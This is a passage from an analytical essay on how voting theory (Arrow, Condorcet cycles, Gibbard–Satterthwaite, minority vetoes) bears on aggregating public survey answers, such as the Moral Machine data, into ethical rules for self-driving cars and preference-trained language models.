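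But following the cycle does no better than tossing a coin. Over the three days, the cars spare three people, then two, then one, for a total of six. Tossing a coin each time would also spare six on average, while following Ana's ranking would spare eight. The cycle also does no better on what Ben and Carla care about, because each group survives one of its two emergencies under the cycle and, on average, under the coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a rule's value to a person by comparing it with random choice. By that standard, following a cycle of equally common dilemmas has no value to anyone.

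### When voters share a scale

Arrow's theorem requires a method to work for any set of rankings, but real people's rankings may vary less than that. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options fit on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. For example, someone whose ideal speed limit is 50 km/h will normally prefer 60 to 70.

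If preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. The rankings behind Condorcet's paradox fail this test however we arrange the options (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Ben ranks X last, Carla ranks Y last and Ana ranks Z last, so somebody ranks the middle option last whichever one it is.

Some questions about cars, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to protect pedestrians, may well have this structure. But options that differ in lives, age and lawfulness cannot be ordered along one line. Barbaro and Kurella explain that when options differ in several ways at once, an overall majority winner is guaranteed only if opinions are distributed with a symmetry that large electorates are very unlikely to have. Designers could avoid this problem by asking about one consideration at a time, but they would then have to decide how to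 combine the answers, which is what they wanted the public to decide.

### Comparing how strongly people care

Voters in Arrow's theorem submit only rankings, which don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include the strength of preferences, and found that the impossibility remains when each person's preferences are measured on a separate scale. To avoid it, the scales also have to be comparable, so that we can say whether Ana's loss is greater than Ben's gain.

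John Harsanyi argued in 1955 for a particular way of combining them. Suppose that individuals and society all follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. Then society's preferences must take the form

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + w_N u_N(x)

where uᵢ(x) is the utility of option x to person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Because W gives each option a single number, it cannot produce a cycle. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums.

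To apply it to the example, let Ana's score for a group be the number of people in it. Ben gives children 2, an adult 1 and elderly people 0. Carla gives 2 for crossing on green, 1 where there is no signal and 0 for crossing on red.

| Voter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The three groups tie, so a slight change of scale determines the collective ranking. If we multiply Ben's scores by 1.1, the means become 1.33, 1.40 and 1.37, and the collective ranking is Y-Z-X, the same as Ben's. If we do this to Ana's or Carla's scores instead, her ranking becomes the collective one. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine whose scores to enlarge. It also implies that tossing a coin between two people with equal claims is no better than picking one of them, which many people who care about fairness would deny.

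In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, the scale comes from the statistical model. The model assumes the same amount of random noise in everyone's choices, so people who answer more consistently get larger weights. But consistency is a doubtful measure of how much a decision matters to a person. Someone who cares intensely about both saving children and saving more people may waver between them, while someone who applies a crude rule without much feeling will not.

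### Letting other options count

Dropping the independence condition allows methods such as the Borda count. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60% of voters rank three options A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. B still wins the Borda count, with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2, but A would win if C were removed.

The usual defence is that C's position indicates how strongly people feel. The minority ranks A two places below B, while the majority ranks B only one place below A, so the minority may care more. But the number of places between two options also depends on which other options are listed, and in a car those are whatever manoeuvres the planning software includes.

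*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) proposes a narrower exception, under which other options may affect the comparison between two candidates only by creating or strengthening cycles that involve both of them. The proposed method discards the majority with the smallest margin in each cycle. A wins the 60–40 example with or without C because there is no cycle.

Suppose instead that 40 voters think like Ana, 35 like Ben and 25 like Carla. X beats Y by 65 votes to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. The method discards Z's win, which has the smallest margin, so X wins overall. Sixty voters preferred saving Z to saving X, and Z would have been saved if the children had not been there. That is hard to explain to Z's family, though any method that picks a single winner from a cycle has to overrule some majority.

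When the three kinds of voter are equally common, all the margins are the same and this method gives a tie. So does the Schwartz rule, which Fioravanti and colleagues discuss as a way of respecting majority preferences even when they form a cycle. The car then has to save one of the groups at random.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that use chance from the start. They give each alternative a probability instead of selecting a winner, with the probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average in majority comparisons. If there are equal numbers of each kind of voter, X, Y and Z each get a one-third chance. If the numbers are 40, 35 and 25, X gets a 50% chance, Z 30% and Y 20%. This is probably the fairest response to a true cycle, but it produces no collective ranking, and two identical emergencies could end with different people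 dead.

### Whether averaging avoids the theorem

The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built avoids Arrow's result by using the strength of preferences as well as their order, an approach that follows Harsanyi and Sen. Its averaged scores always yield a ranking. This is a legitimate way to avoid the result if the comparison between people's scales is sound.

Familiar voting rules provably agree once the weights have been averaged, but this doesn't rule out cycles in the voters' actual majority preferences. Fioravanti and colleagues write that their own results of this kind avoid many of voting theory's impossibilities. However, their theorem about majorities applies only to a "compatible" model of preferences, which they define as one in which majority preferences form a consistent ranking. The theorem therefore assumes that cycles do not occur. Averaging guarantees that the averaged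 model meets this assumption, but it leaves the voters' own preferences unchanged.

Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, using the scores in the table, Ana and Carla, who each score X one point above Y, choose X with probability 0.84, while Ben, who scores X two points below Y, chooses it with probability 0.02. In a large electorate with equal numbers of each kind of voter, 57% would choose X over Y. By the same calculation, 57% would choose Y over Z and 57% Z over X, so the majority preferences form a cycle even when we allow for noise in people's choices.

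The averaged model instead describes an electorate split 50–50 on every pair. If Ben's scores are 10% larger, it describes an electorate that slightly prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Y would then be a winner under every voting rule that meets the theorem's conditions, although about 57% of the real voters would still choose X over Y.

The same issue arises when developers train language models on people's comparisons of replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the usual method gives each reply a single reward score, which forces the replies into one ranking even if majority preferences among them go in a circle.

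### Majorities on linked questions

A public body normally has to give reasons for a rule, and majorities can be inconsistent about those reasons too. In the failed-brakes case, the car can kill either the elderly jaywalkers or its passengers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree that the car should protect its passengers if and only if the pedestrians helped create the danger and doing so weakens a person's claim to protection.

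| Voter | Did the pedestrians help create the danger? | Does that weaken a claim? | Should the car protect its passengers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that it goes beyond simple majority voting. No procedure can accept any consistent set of opinions from each voter, treat all voters alike, decide every question by the same rule using only people's answers to that question, and always reach consistent conclusions.

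*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) shows that Condorcet's paradox has the same form. We can treat "Is X better than Y?", "Is Y better than Z?" and "Is X better than Z?" as three yes-or-no questions. Anyone who answers yes to the first two must answer yes to the third. Ana, Ben and Carla each follow this rule in the original example, but their majority answers break it.

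A group can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the reasons and drawing the conclusion from them. In the table's example, the car would then protect its passengers even though two of the three voters object. If there were three reasons and each voter rejected a different one, every reason would pass two to one, and the car would do something that all three voters oppose.

The group could instead vote only on the conclusion, as Moral Machine users did. The car would do what most people want, but the group could not honestly explain why, because a majority accepts each of the reasons for doing the opposite. This is awkward for an assembly that has to publish its reasoning. Members can discuss the conflict and revise their views, but no theorem guarantees that they will agree.

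### How often cycles occur

If majorities hardly ever cycle in practice, Arrow's theorem is a weak objection to collective rankings, and evidence from elections suggests that cycles are rare. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) produced a cycle. One election, Peru's 2011 presidential race, lacked an overall majority winner, but a winner appeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

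They attribute this to ideology. Most voters see parties on a scale from left to right, and few rank the middle party last. Cycles can be absent even when some voters' preferences don't fit the scale. Among three Dutch parties in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences, and there was no cycle, although two of the margins were very narrow. Disagreement along several dimensions doesn't necessarily cause cycles either. In 83% of the elections, it took two or three underlying factors to account for people's ratings, yet cycles were still almost absent.

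Dilemmas may be different, because people have no familiar scale on which to place three pensioners, two children and a law-abiding adult. There are also many more possible options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as options are added. With three voters, a set of three options has a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle. If 120 options are divided into 40 separate sets, the chance that at least one set produces a cycle is 1 − (17/18)⁴⁰, or about 90%. But people's preferences are not random, and one cycle among millions of dilemmas would be little reason to reject a rule that worked for all the others.

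Cycles seem easier to find when each vote represents a single criterion, as it does for Ana, Ben and Carla. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared AI models in 57 subjects of a knowledge test, treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. It found cycles in 51 subjects, but this figure is not comparable with the 0.06% for elections, because the paper searched many combinations of measures and models and counted a subject if it found even one cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) gathered 7,582 sets of rankings from sources such as sports results, music charts and quality-of-life measures, and found that most had an option that beat all the others. The likelihood of cycles therefore depends largely on whether people weigh several considerations against each other or let one override the rest.

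The Moral Machine data give some reason to expect cycles. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that Moral Machine users often disagreed about which option to prefer, while people asked about kidney allocation mostly disagreed about how strongly to prefer it. The average majority margin was 0.41 for the Moral Machine and 0.66 for kidneys. A cycle of three needs at least one fairly close vote. No voter can agree with all three of its majorities, so the majority shares add up to at most 200%, and at least one must be two-thirds or less. Cycles of three would be impossible if every comparison were as lopsided as the one between young and old, which split about three to one.

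Noothigattu and colleagues' test also gives a rough upper limit on how often cycles occur. With two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, and their averaged model disagreed with the majority in only 1.8% of cases. A cycle requires at least one such disagreement among its three pairs, so if the test cases are typical, cycles can affect at most about 5.4% of sets of three. That is not very reassuring, since random preferences in a large electorate would produce cycles in only about 9% of sets. The limit also applies to fitted models of voters rather than the voters themselves, and Wojtowicz and colleagues found that similar models of individual Moral Machine users predicted only about 60% of their choices.

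Ingham, quoted in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, argues that even if cycles never occur, Arrow's theorem threatens the idea that majority preferences make a decision legitimate. If majority preference gives a rule its authority, we should be able to say which rule would have had authority if people had disagreed in a different way. A regulator who needs a rule for the people who actually exist can reasonably worry less about this.

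The regulator needs to know how often real majorities cycle, but the existing data cannot show this directly because the Moral Machine collected fewer than two answers for each possible dilemma. A better study would select, say, 300 sets of three groups in which numbers, age and lawfulness conflict, and ask 1,000 people from a representative sample about each pair. This would require 900,000 answers, about 2% of what the Moral Machine collected, and would be enough to distinguish a 57% majority from an even split. If cycles were as rare as they are among political parties, a collective ranking would describe something real about the public. If they appeared in a tenth of the sets, the designers' choice of method would decide who lives in many of the hardest cases, and the designers could not defend the result simply as what the public wanted.

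## What averaging does to minorities and honest answers

A collective ranking can be free of cycles and still give the same people their way every time. If 51% of voters agree about every dilemma, the other 49% have no influence on the outcome of a majority vote. Averaging preference vectors seems less harsh on the minority, because everyone's weights affect the result. Feffer and colleagues worked out how far a minority can shift the average, and whether people get the result closest to their own preferences by answering honestly.

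### Two groups and an angle

In their model, a majority and a minority disagree, and the members of each group share one preference vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Suppose that options differ in only two features, how well they protect pedestrians rather than passengers and how much they favour the young. A majority that cares only about pedestrians has the arrow (1, 0), and a minority that cares only about youth has the arrow (0, 1), at a right angle to the first. Every arrow has length 1, so neither group gains influence from larger weights.

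The difference between the two options in a dilemma is also an arrow. A group prefers the first option if this difference points within 90° of the group's own arrow, and otherwise it prefers the second. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference is equally likely to point in any direction. The probability that the groups agree is then

agreement = (π − angle between the groups) / π

with the angle in radians, so that π is 180°. Groups at 90° agree about half of all dilemmas, and groups at 150° agree about one in six.

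If α is the minority's share of the population, the average is C = (1 − α)A + αD, where A is the majority's arrow and D the minority's. C lies between the two. When C and A favour different options, C must be siding with D, and by the same reasoning as before this happens in proportion to the angle between C and A. So

minority's share of disputes = angle between C and A / angle between D and A

If a 30% minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average is (0.7, 0.3). This is 23.2° from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23.2 / 90, or about 26%, of disputes between the two groups. If the minority instead mainly wants to protect passengers and somewhat favours the young, its arrow is (−0.87, 0.5), which is 150° from the majority's. The average is then (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8° from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 18.8 / 150, or 12.5%, of disputes.

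| Angle between groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Angle from average to majority | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

Under averaging, the minority wins the smallest share of disputes when it disagrees most with the majority. A 30% minority wins a dispute only if the gap between the two options' scores is at least 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as large for the minority as for the majority. When the two groups' preferences are at right angles, many dilemmas matter a lot to one group and little to the other, so the minority can win some disputes. When their preferences are directly opposed, every dilemma matters equally to both groups, and the larger group always wins.

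Even so, a separate majority vote on each dilemma would give this minority nothing, so averaging is better for them if everyone answers honestly.

### When honesty does not pay

If the majority learns what the minority has reported in the right-angle case, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43), pretending that it would rather spare the old. The average becomes (0.63, 0), which points exactly along the majority's true preference, so the minority wins no disputes.

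The minority can exaggerate too. If the majority is honest, the minority can report (−0.43, 0.90), pretending that it wants passengers protected. This turns the average 25.4° away from the majority's report and raises the minority's share from 26% to 28%. A 30% minority can't turn the average any further, because the limit for a minority of size α is arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

The majority has no such limit. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that puts the average exactly on its own true preference. A pair of reports is stable if neither group could do better by changing only its own report (game theorists call this a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium). When the reports are stable, the majority wins every dispute, because if the average were anywhere other than on its true preference, it could do better by changing its report. In the right-angle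 case, the minority wins no disputes even though its honest report is already its best reply to the majority's lie.

A stable pair of reports exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 125° for a 45% minority. Beyond the limit, each group has a reason to change its report in response to the other's, and the result may depend on when the survey closes.

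### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A different voting rule would not remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved a theorem, related to Arrow's, about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, the only such rules that are *strategy-proof*, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets their way.

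Misreporting can do a lot of damage under the Borda count. In the earlier example, 60% of voters rank three options A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A, and B wins. If the majority dishonestly ranks B last, A wins with 1.2 points to C's 1.0. The minority, which likes A least, can respond by ranking C first. C then wins with 1.4 points, although every voter prefers B to C.

In a majority vote between two options, voters have no reason to lie, because a false vote can only help the option they like less. A designer could therefore hold a separate vote on each two-way dilemma. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategy-proof across a whole set of decisions if people's preferences follow preference vectors. But separate votes can produce cycles, and under this method a fixed minority never wins.

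The theorem also doesn't show that lying is easy or common. A voter needs fairly good information about how everyone else will vote to know which lie would help.

### How much the two-group result shows

Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real groups are not uniform and say they assumed uniformity to make the analysis clear. They expect the problems to persist when opinions vary within groups. That seems right when people answer honestly, but the size of the minority's shortfall depends on how far apart the groups are. Moral Machine users did not divide into opposing camps by age, sex or religion. Two groups that lean the same way on every factor must be less than 90° apart, so by the formula a 30% minority defined by age, sex or religion would win at least 26% of its disputes. People who share an unpopular opinion could be much further from the majority, and would then do much worse.

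The formula also assumes that emergencies differ in random directions. Real ones do not, and if most of them depend on the feature the majority cares about, the minority will win less often than the formula predicts. The formula further assumes that all arrows are the same length, but they vary in the system that *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes. If the minority's weights were 2.33 times as large as the majority's, it would win half of the disputes in the right-angle case.

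The strategic result also requires each group to know the other's size and what it reports. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members need not coordinate, since each person who wants the group's preferred outcome has the same reason to misreport. But one answer among 1.3 million barely changes the average, so few people would bother to study how others are voting. Moral Machine users also had no reason to think their answers would be used to program a car, so the honest case is a better guide to the existing data. Strategic misreporting is a concern for any future survey whose answers are binding, especially if it has few participants or if an organization such as a motoring club can tell its members what to say.

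A test on the Moral Machine data suggests that pooling favours majorities. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) fitted a separate model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds with 100 options each. They also trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. Despite the equal samples, the combined model did not give each country's views proportionate influence, and it chose the option with the most votes in 84% of rounds. The test used options on which the countries disagreed, because randomly chosen ones usually produced very similar preferences, so it doesn't measure how much countries disagree overall.

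### Medians, lotteries and taking turns

Designers can discourage exaggeration by replacing the average with a median. For each feature, they line up everyone's weights and take the middle one. Someone whose weight for youth is already above the median gains nothing by reporting a larger one. This median is strategy-proof for individuals, though a group acting together can sometimes manipulate it. In the two-group model, however, the middle weight always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues suggest this might be considered worse than averaging.

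Another remedy is to pick one voter at random and follow that voter's preference. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's answer matters only if that voter is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. A 30% minority gets its way in 30% of disputes on average. But after each draw, everyone else's opinion has no effect. Gibbard thought the method left too much to chance, and the voter who is drawn might be the one who despises homeless people.

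How often the draw takes place matters. A single draw for all cars would give the minority a 30% chance of deciding every dispute for years, while a new draw in each emergency would let it decide about 30% of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a designer can reproduce the average effect of repeated draws with one model that answers probabilistically, so nobody has to draw a name.

They also show when a random draw does the most harm. Suppose a small group cares enormously about one feature and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. The draw will usually follow the slight preference, and there is no limit to how far total welfare can fall below the best achievable level. They found only limited losses in their data on trolley problems, kidneys, food donations and chatbot replies, because none of those populations was divided this way.

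Chandak and colleagues propose taking turns more systematically. Under their rules, a group that makes up 30% of voters and agrees in every round should get at least about 30% of the decisions. One of the rules, Sequential Phragmén, does this by giving people less influence after they have had their way. On the Moral Machine rounds, such rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries than the combined model did. But no proportional rule of this kind can be strategy-proof, because a voter whose favourite is going to win anyway can benefit from hiding that support and saving influence for later.

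Taking turns works well for hiring, an example from Chandak and colleagues, because a department can hire a specialist in one field this year and in another next year. It is much harder to defend for self-driving cars, because a pedestrian's family would learn that the car hit her because the people who would have spared her had won the previous dispute.

### Collective consent and the minority veto

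A procedure can let a minority rule out the options it finds worst, instead of giving it a share of the decisions. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) develop this idea as *collective consent* in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Each voter ranks or scores the options and states which ones are acceptable. The procedure returns every option that society can consent to, which may be all of them or none, and leaves the final choice to a later step.

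Dong and colleagues give three reasons for blocking an option:

- *Too little support*: too few voters find it acceptable.
- *Harm to a minority*: it comes at the disproportionate expense of a group with shared objections.
- *A decisively better option*: for example, some voters object to it while everybody accepts another.

The minority veto adapts an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer a large enough set of other options. For a group with a share s of the voters, that set must contain more than a fraction 1 − s of all the options. If there are 100 possible policies, 30% of the voters can block one if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer the same set of more than 70 others. The options that no group can block form the *veto core*. Moulin showed that if a group's power to block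 exceeded its share of the voters, every option might be blocked.

This basic veto doesn't block options that have little support but no united opposition. Dong and colleagues also define an approval-weighted version, which compares the number of objectors with the number of people who accept the option instead of with the whole electorate. A group with a share s of the voters can block a fraction s / (1 − s) of the options it dislikes if everyone outside the group accepts them. A tenth of the voters can block 11%, three-tenths can block 43%, and half can block 100%. Small groups therefore have roughly proportional power, and an option is blocked unless at least half of the voters accept it.

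To address the third reason, Dong and colleagues then compare the surviving options in pairs. They keep each option that matches or beats every other survivor, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. If any options have unanimous approval, only those remain.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedures on the Moral Machine data, with 137 countries as voters. Each country had a vector of 24 weights fitted to its users' answers, and the options were 100 randomly generated policies for resolving dilemmas. The data did not include which policies each country found acceptable, so the researchers inferred this from the weights, for instance by counting a country's top 20%, 30% or 40% of policies as acceptable. They ran 60 elections.

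In all 60 Moral Machine elections, which used countries as voters, the basic veto core allowed at least one policy without majority support, while the approval-weighted version never did. But a plain majority threshold, with no minority veto, also never allowed a policy that the basic veto would have blocked. In the corresponding kidney elections, which used individual people as voters, the majority threshold allowed such a policy in 37 of 60. Every Moral Machine election had at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted, and the full procedure returned only policies that all of them accepted.

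Unanimity among 137 countries is remarkable, even though a model inferred what each country would accept. It also means that these elections hardly tested how well minorities are protected, because no bloc of countries objected. Each country's vector summarises its users' pooled answers, so people who disagreed with their compatriots had lost most of their influence before the vote. The kidney result suggests that a veto matters more when individuals vote.

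The veto also has drawbacks. A group's power depends on the list of options, so whoever writes the list can weaken an objection by adding policies that the group dislikes even more. The basic veto also gives a minority no protection in a single emergency with two outcomes, where only a majority can block either one, so it suits choosing among general policies in advance. Even then, the car still needs a policy to follow if every option is blocked. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are truthful, and leave for later work the question of whether groups could gain by exaggerating what they find unacceptable.

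### Strategic feedback to AI systems

Developers face the same difficulty when they train language models on people's comparisons of replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the usual training method ranks replies by their Borda scores, which measure how often people prefer a reply to a randomly chosen alternative. This scoring favours broadly acceptable replies over ones that some people love and others hate. It also gives people a reason to rank a strong rival to their favourite last, as in the example with A, B and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers should choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers so that the result stays reliable when people try to manipulate it.

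One dishonest participant can make a model almost as bad as possible for the group. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for a method that estimates each person's weights and then maximises average welfare. In their example, one person disagrees with everybody else and pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. They also used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove a limit on strategy-proof methods, which fully prevent such manipulation. In the worst case, a strategy-proof method with k participants achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, so ten participants might get a tenth of what an honest group could have had.

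One proposed compromise is a cautious version of the median, under which the gain from lying shrinks as each person answers more questions. It relies on the designer being able to adjust the average amount of each feature independently. That is doubtful for a car, since sparing more children will sometimes mean sparing fewer people overall.

Wojtowicz and colleagues are more encouraging about ordinary training, which pools everyone's answers without recording who gave them. They find that it has the same average effect as drawing a random voter each time, provided that people answer consistently, the training questions resemble those the model will face later, and each person's share of the answers is the same for every question. Under those conditions, nobody gains by lying, and minorities get proportionate influence. But this holds only while the model keeps answering probabilistically.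 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes how stronger optimisation concentrates a model on its highest-scoring replies and amplifies majority views.

### Whether a proportionate share is the right aim

Feffer and colleagues treat it as a sign of unfairness when a minority wins a share of disputes below α. There is a good argument for this standard. People who always lose have little reason to accept a procedure as theirs, and a 30% minority that wins 30% of disputes has had an equal say in a straightforward sense.

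But counting disputes ignores how much each one matters. Suppose we score each rule by how well it satisfies a group's preferences, weighted by their strength, so that a group would score 100 if it decided every case and 0 if a coin toss did. In the right-angle case, the minority scores 39 under averaging and 30 under a randomly drawn voter. It wins fewer disputes under averaging, but it wins the ones it cares about most. The majority also does better under averaging, scoring 92 instead of 70. At 150°, the minority does worse under averaging, scoring −66 compared with −31 under the random voter. These scores assume that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences. If we can, a proportionate share of victories is sometimes worse for everyone.

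A designer could instead guarantee every person or group a minimum score. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this while maximising total welfare. Their method amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the minimum is zero, the 30% minority at 150° wins 40% of disputes and the majority's score falls from 95 to 50. The same minimum would give a directly opposed minority half of all disputes, however small it was. A group would therefore have more influence the more strongly it opposed everyone else. That is hard to justify, and groups could easily exploit it by exaggerating their disagreement.

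The minority in all these calculations is a group of people who share an opinion, and who may not be the people in danger. Jaques's elderly shoppers are a minority at risk from a rule that favours the young, but many of them may support the rule. Settling 30% of the disputes the way the rule's opponents want would save some elderly people, but only as a side effect of satisfying those opponents. And if 30% of voters wanted cars to hit homeless people before executives, they would have no claim to get their way in 30% of those emergencies, or in any. The case for using fixed rights to limit what majorities can impose therefore applies to minorities too.

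Letting a group win a proportionate share of disputes makes most sense when it is voting on dangers to its own members, as when wheelchair users ask cars to leave them more room. Even then, they are owed protection from an unfair share of the danger rather than a share of the wins, and a regulator could check for that protection by counting injuries.

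## Whether survey answers record settled preferences

Using averages, medians or vetoes to combine survey answers assumes that people have preferences for the survey to record. Someone whose answer changes within days, or who would have chosen a third option if the survey had offered one, may have no settled view to aggregate. Researchers have tested whether people have settled views with traffic dilemmas and, more thoroughly, with questions about who should receive a donated kidney.

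### When equal treatment is an option

Moral Machine users had to save one group or the other. Bigman and Gray suspected that this requirement had produced the apparent preferences for women, the young and people of higher status, and they tested this in three studies in 2019.

The researchers recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain for the main study, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. They dropped 647 who failed attention checks, which left 2,352. Of these, 1,129 chose between two policies for self-driving cars, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 also had a third option, treating both groups' lives equally. Each question concerned a single feature, whereas the Moral Machine's pictures combined several.

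In Bigman and Gray's study, 87.7% of people who had to choose between men and women saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. People were assigned to the two versions at random, so both groups should have held much the same opinions, and at least 85% of people would have given both answers. These answers need not be contradictory, because someone can lean towards saving the woman if forced to choose and still not want every car's software to take sex into account.

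When forced to choose, the study's fairly representative samples gave answers that closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. The surplus of young men among the Moral Machine's users therefore probably affected its results less than critics feared, at least for these two countries. The list of permitted answers affected results much more.

Bigman and Gray tested whether people had chosen "treat equally" because it was the only option that didn't mention killing. They asked another 843 Americans about a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law. In the last study, 993 Americans chose between a car that considered only features of the situation,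 such as the number of lives, and one that also considered age, sex, status and similar traits. Nearly 90% would allow only the first kind on the road. But this choice bundled the traits together, so someone who wanted cars to favour children but not executives would also have had to reject the second car.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the method affects the result but doubt that the new method is better. They point out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately, and that fewer people would choose it with that wording. Even the milder rewording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They add that a Moral Machine user who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it when answering. If millions had done so, the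 measured effect of age would have been close to zero.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a person who wants cars to ignore age still has to click on one of the pictures and may well choose the one where the child lives. The 85% who would both save women and choose equal treatment show that this combination can be common.

The reply's best evidence comes from the sliders that Moral Machine users could adjust after their 13 decisions. A user who wanted equal treatment could leave a slider in the middle, and the wording didn't make the middle sound kinder than the ends. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for lawful pedestrians all still appeared. For sex, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers, the most common setting was equality, which fits the weak effects in the main experiment. The two sets of results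 clearly conflicted only on status, where users had favoured executives in the pictures but set the slider to equality.

However, the software started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices just made, rather than in the middle, and people tend to stay near a starting point. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but far fewer moved some of the sliders. The starting positions make the result for age less convincing but the result for status more so, because users had to move away from their own earlier choices to reach equality on status. The two methods still give very different results on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment in the main study, while most slider users favoured the young.

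Awad and colleagues allow that the methods may be measuring one stable set of preferences in different ways, or drawing out different parts of preferences that are "fragmented" and have not yet solidified.

### A positive average without a majority

Even if everyone's preferences were stable, the usual summary of them, the AMCE, could mislead. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that a positive AMCE for the young does not imply that most people prefer to spare the young. Conjoint experiments are surveys like the Moral Machine, in which the options differ in several randomly chosen features at once.

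Suppose 40% of people always spare the young. The other 60% spare the more lawful side, or the old if both sides are equally lawful. In half the cases one side is more lawful, and that side is equally likely to be the young or the old.

| Case | How often | Share who spare the young | Whom the majority spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally lawful | 50% | 40% | The old |
| Only the young are lawful | 25% | 100% | The young |
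| Only the old are lawful | 25% | 40% | The old |

People spare the young 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of the time, and the old 45% of the time. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is therefore 0.10 in favour of the young, although 60% of people prefer to spare the old when other things are equal. An engineer who favoured the young because of this result would go against the majority in three-quarters of the cases.

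This happens because the AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how much it affects their choices. For the 40%, age decides everything, so their own AMCE is 1. For the 60%, age matters only in the half of the cases where lawfulness is equal, so theirs is −0.5. The overall figure is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10. If d is the share of cases in which lawfulness differs, the general formula for this population is

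AMCE(young) = 0.6d − 0.2

so the survey appears to favour the old when d is below one-third and the young when it is above. Nobody's opinion changes in between.

It is plausible that some people decide by one feature and use others only to break ties. *Lexicographic preferences in candidate choice* argues that voters choose political candidates this way, looking first at party and considering sex and race mostly when party doesn't settle the choice. Abramson and colleagues give an example with five voters, which Imai (2020) reproduces in *Conjoint Controversy*. Three care mainly about party and slightly prefer men, while two care mainly about sex and prefer women. A man beats a woman of the same party by three votes to two, yet the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for men is −1/15.

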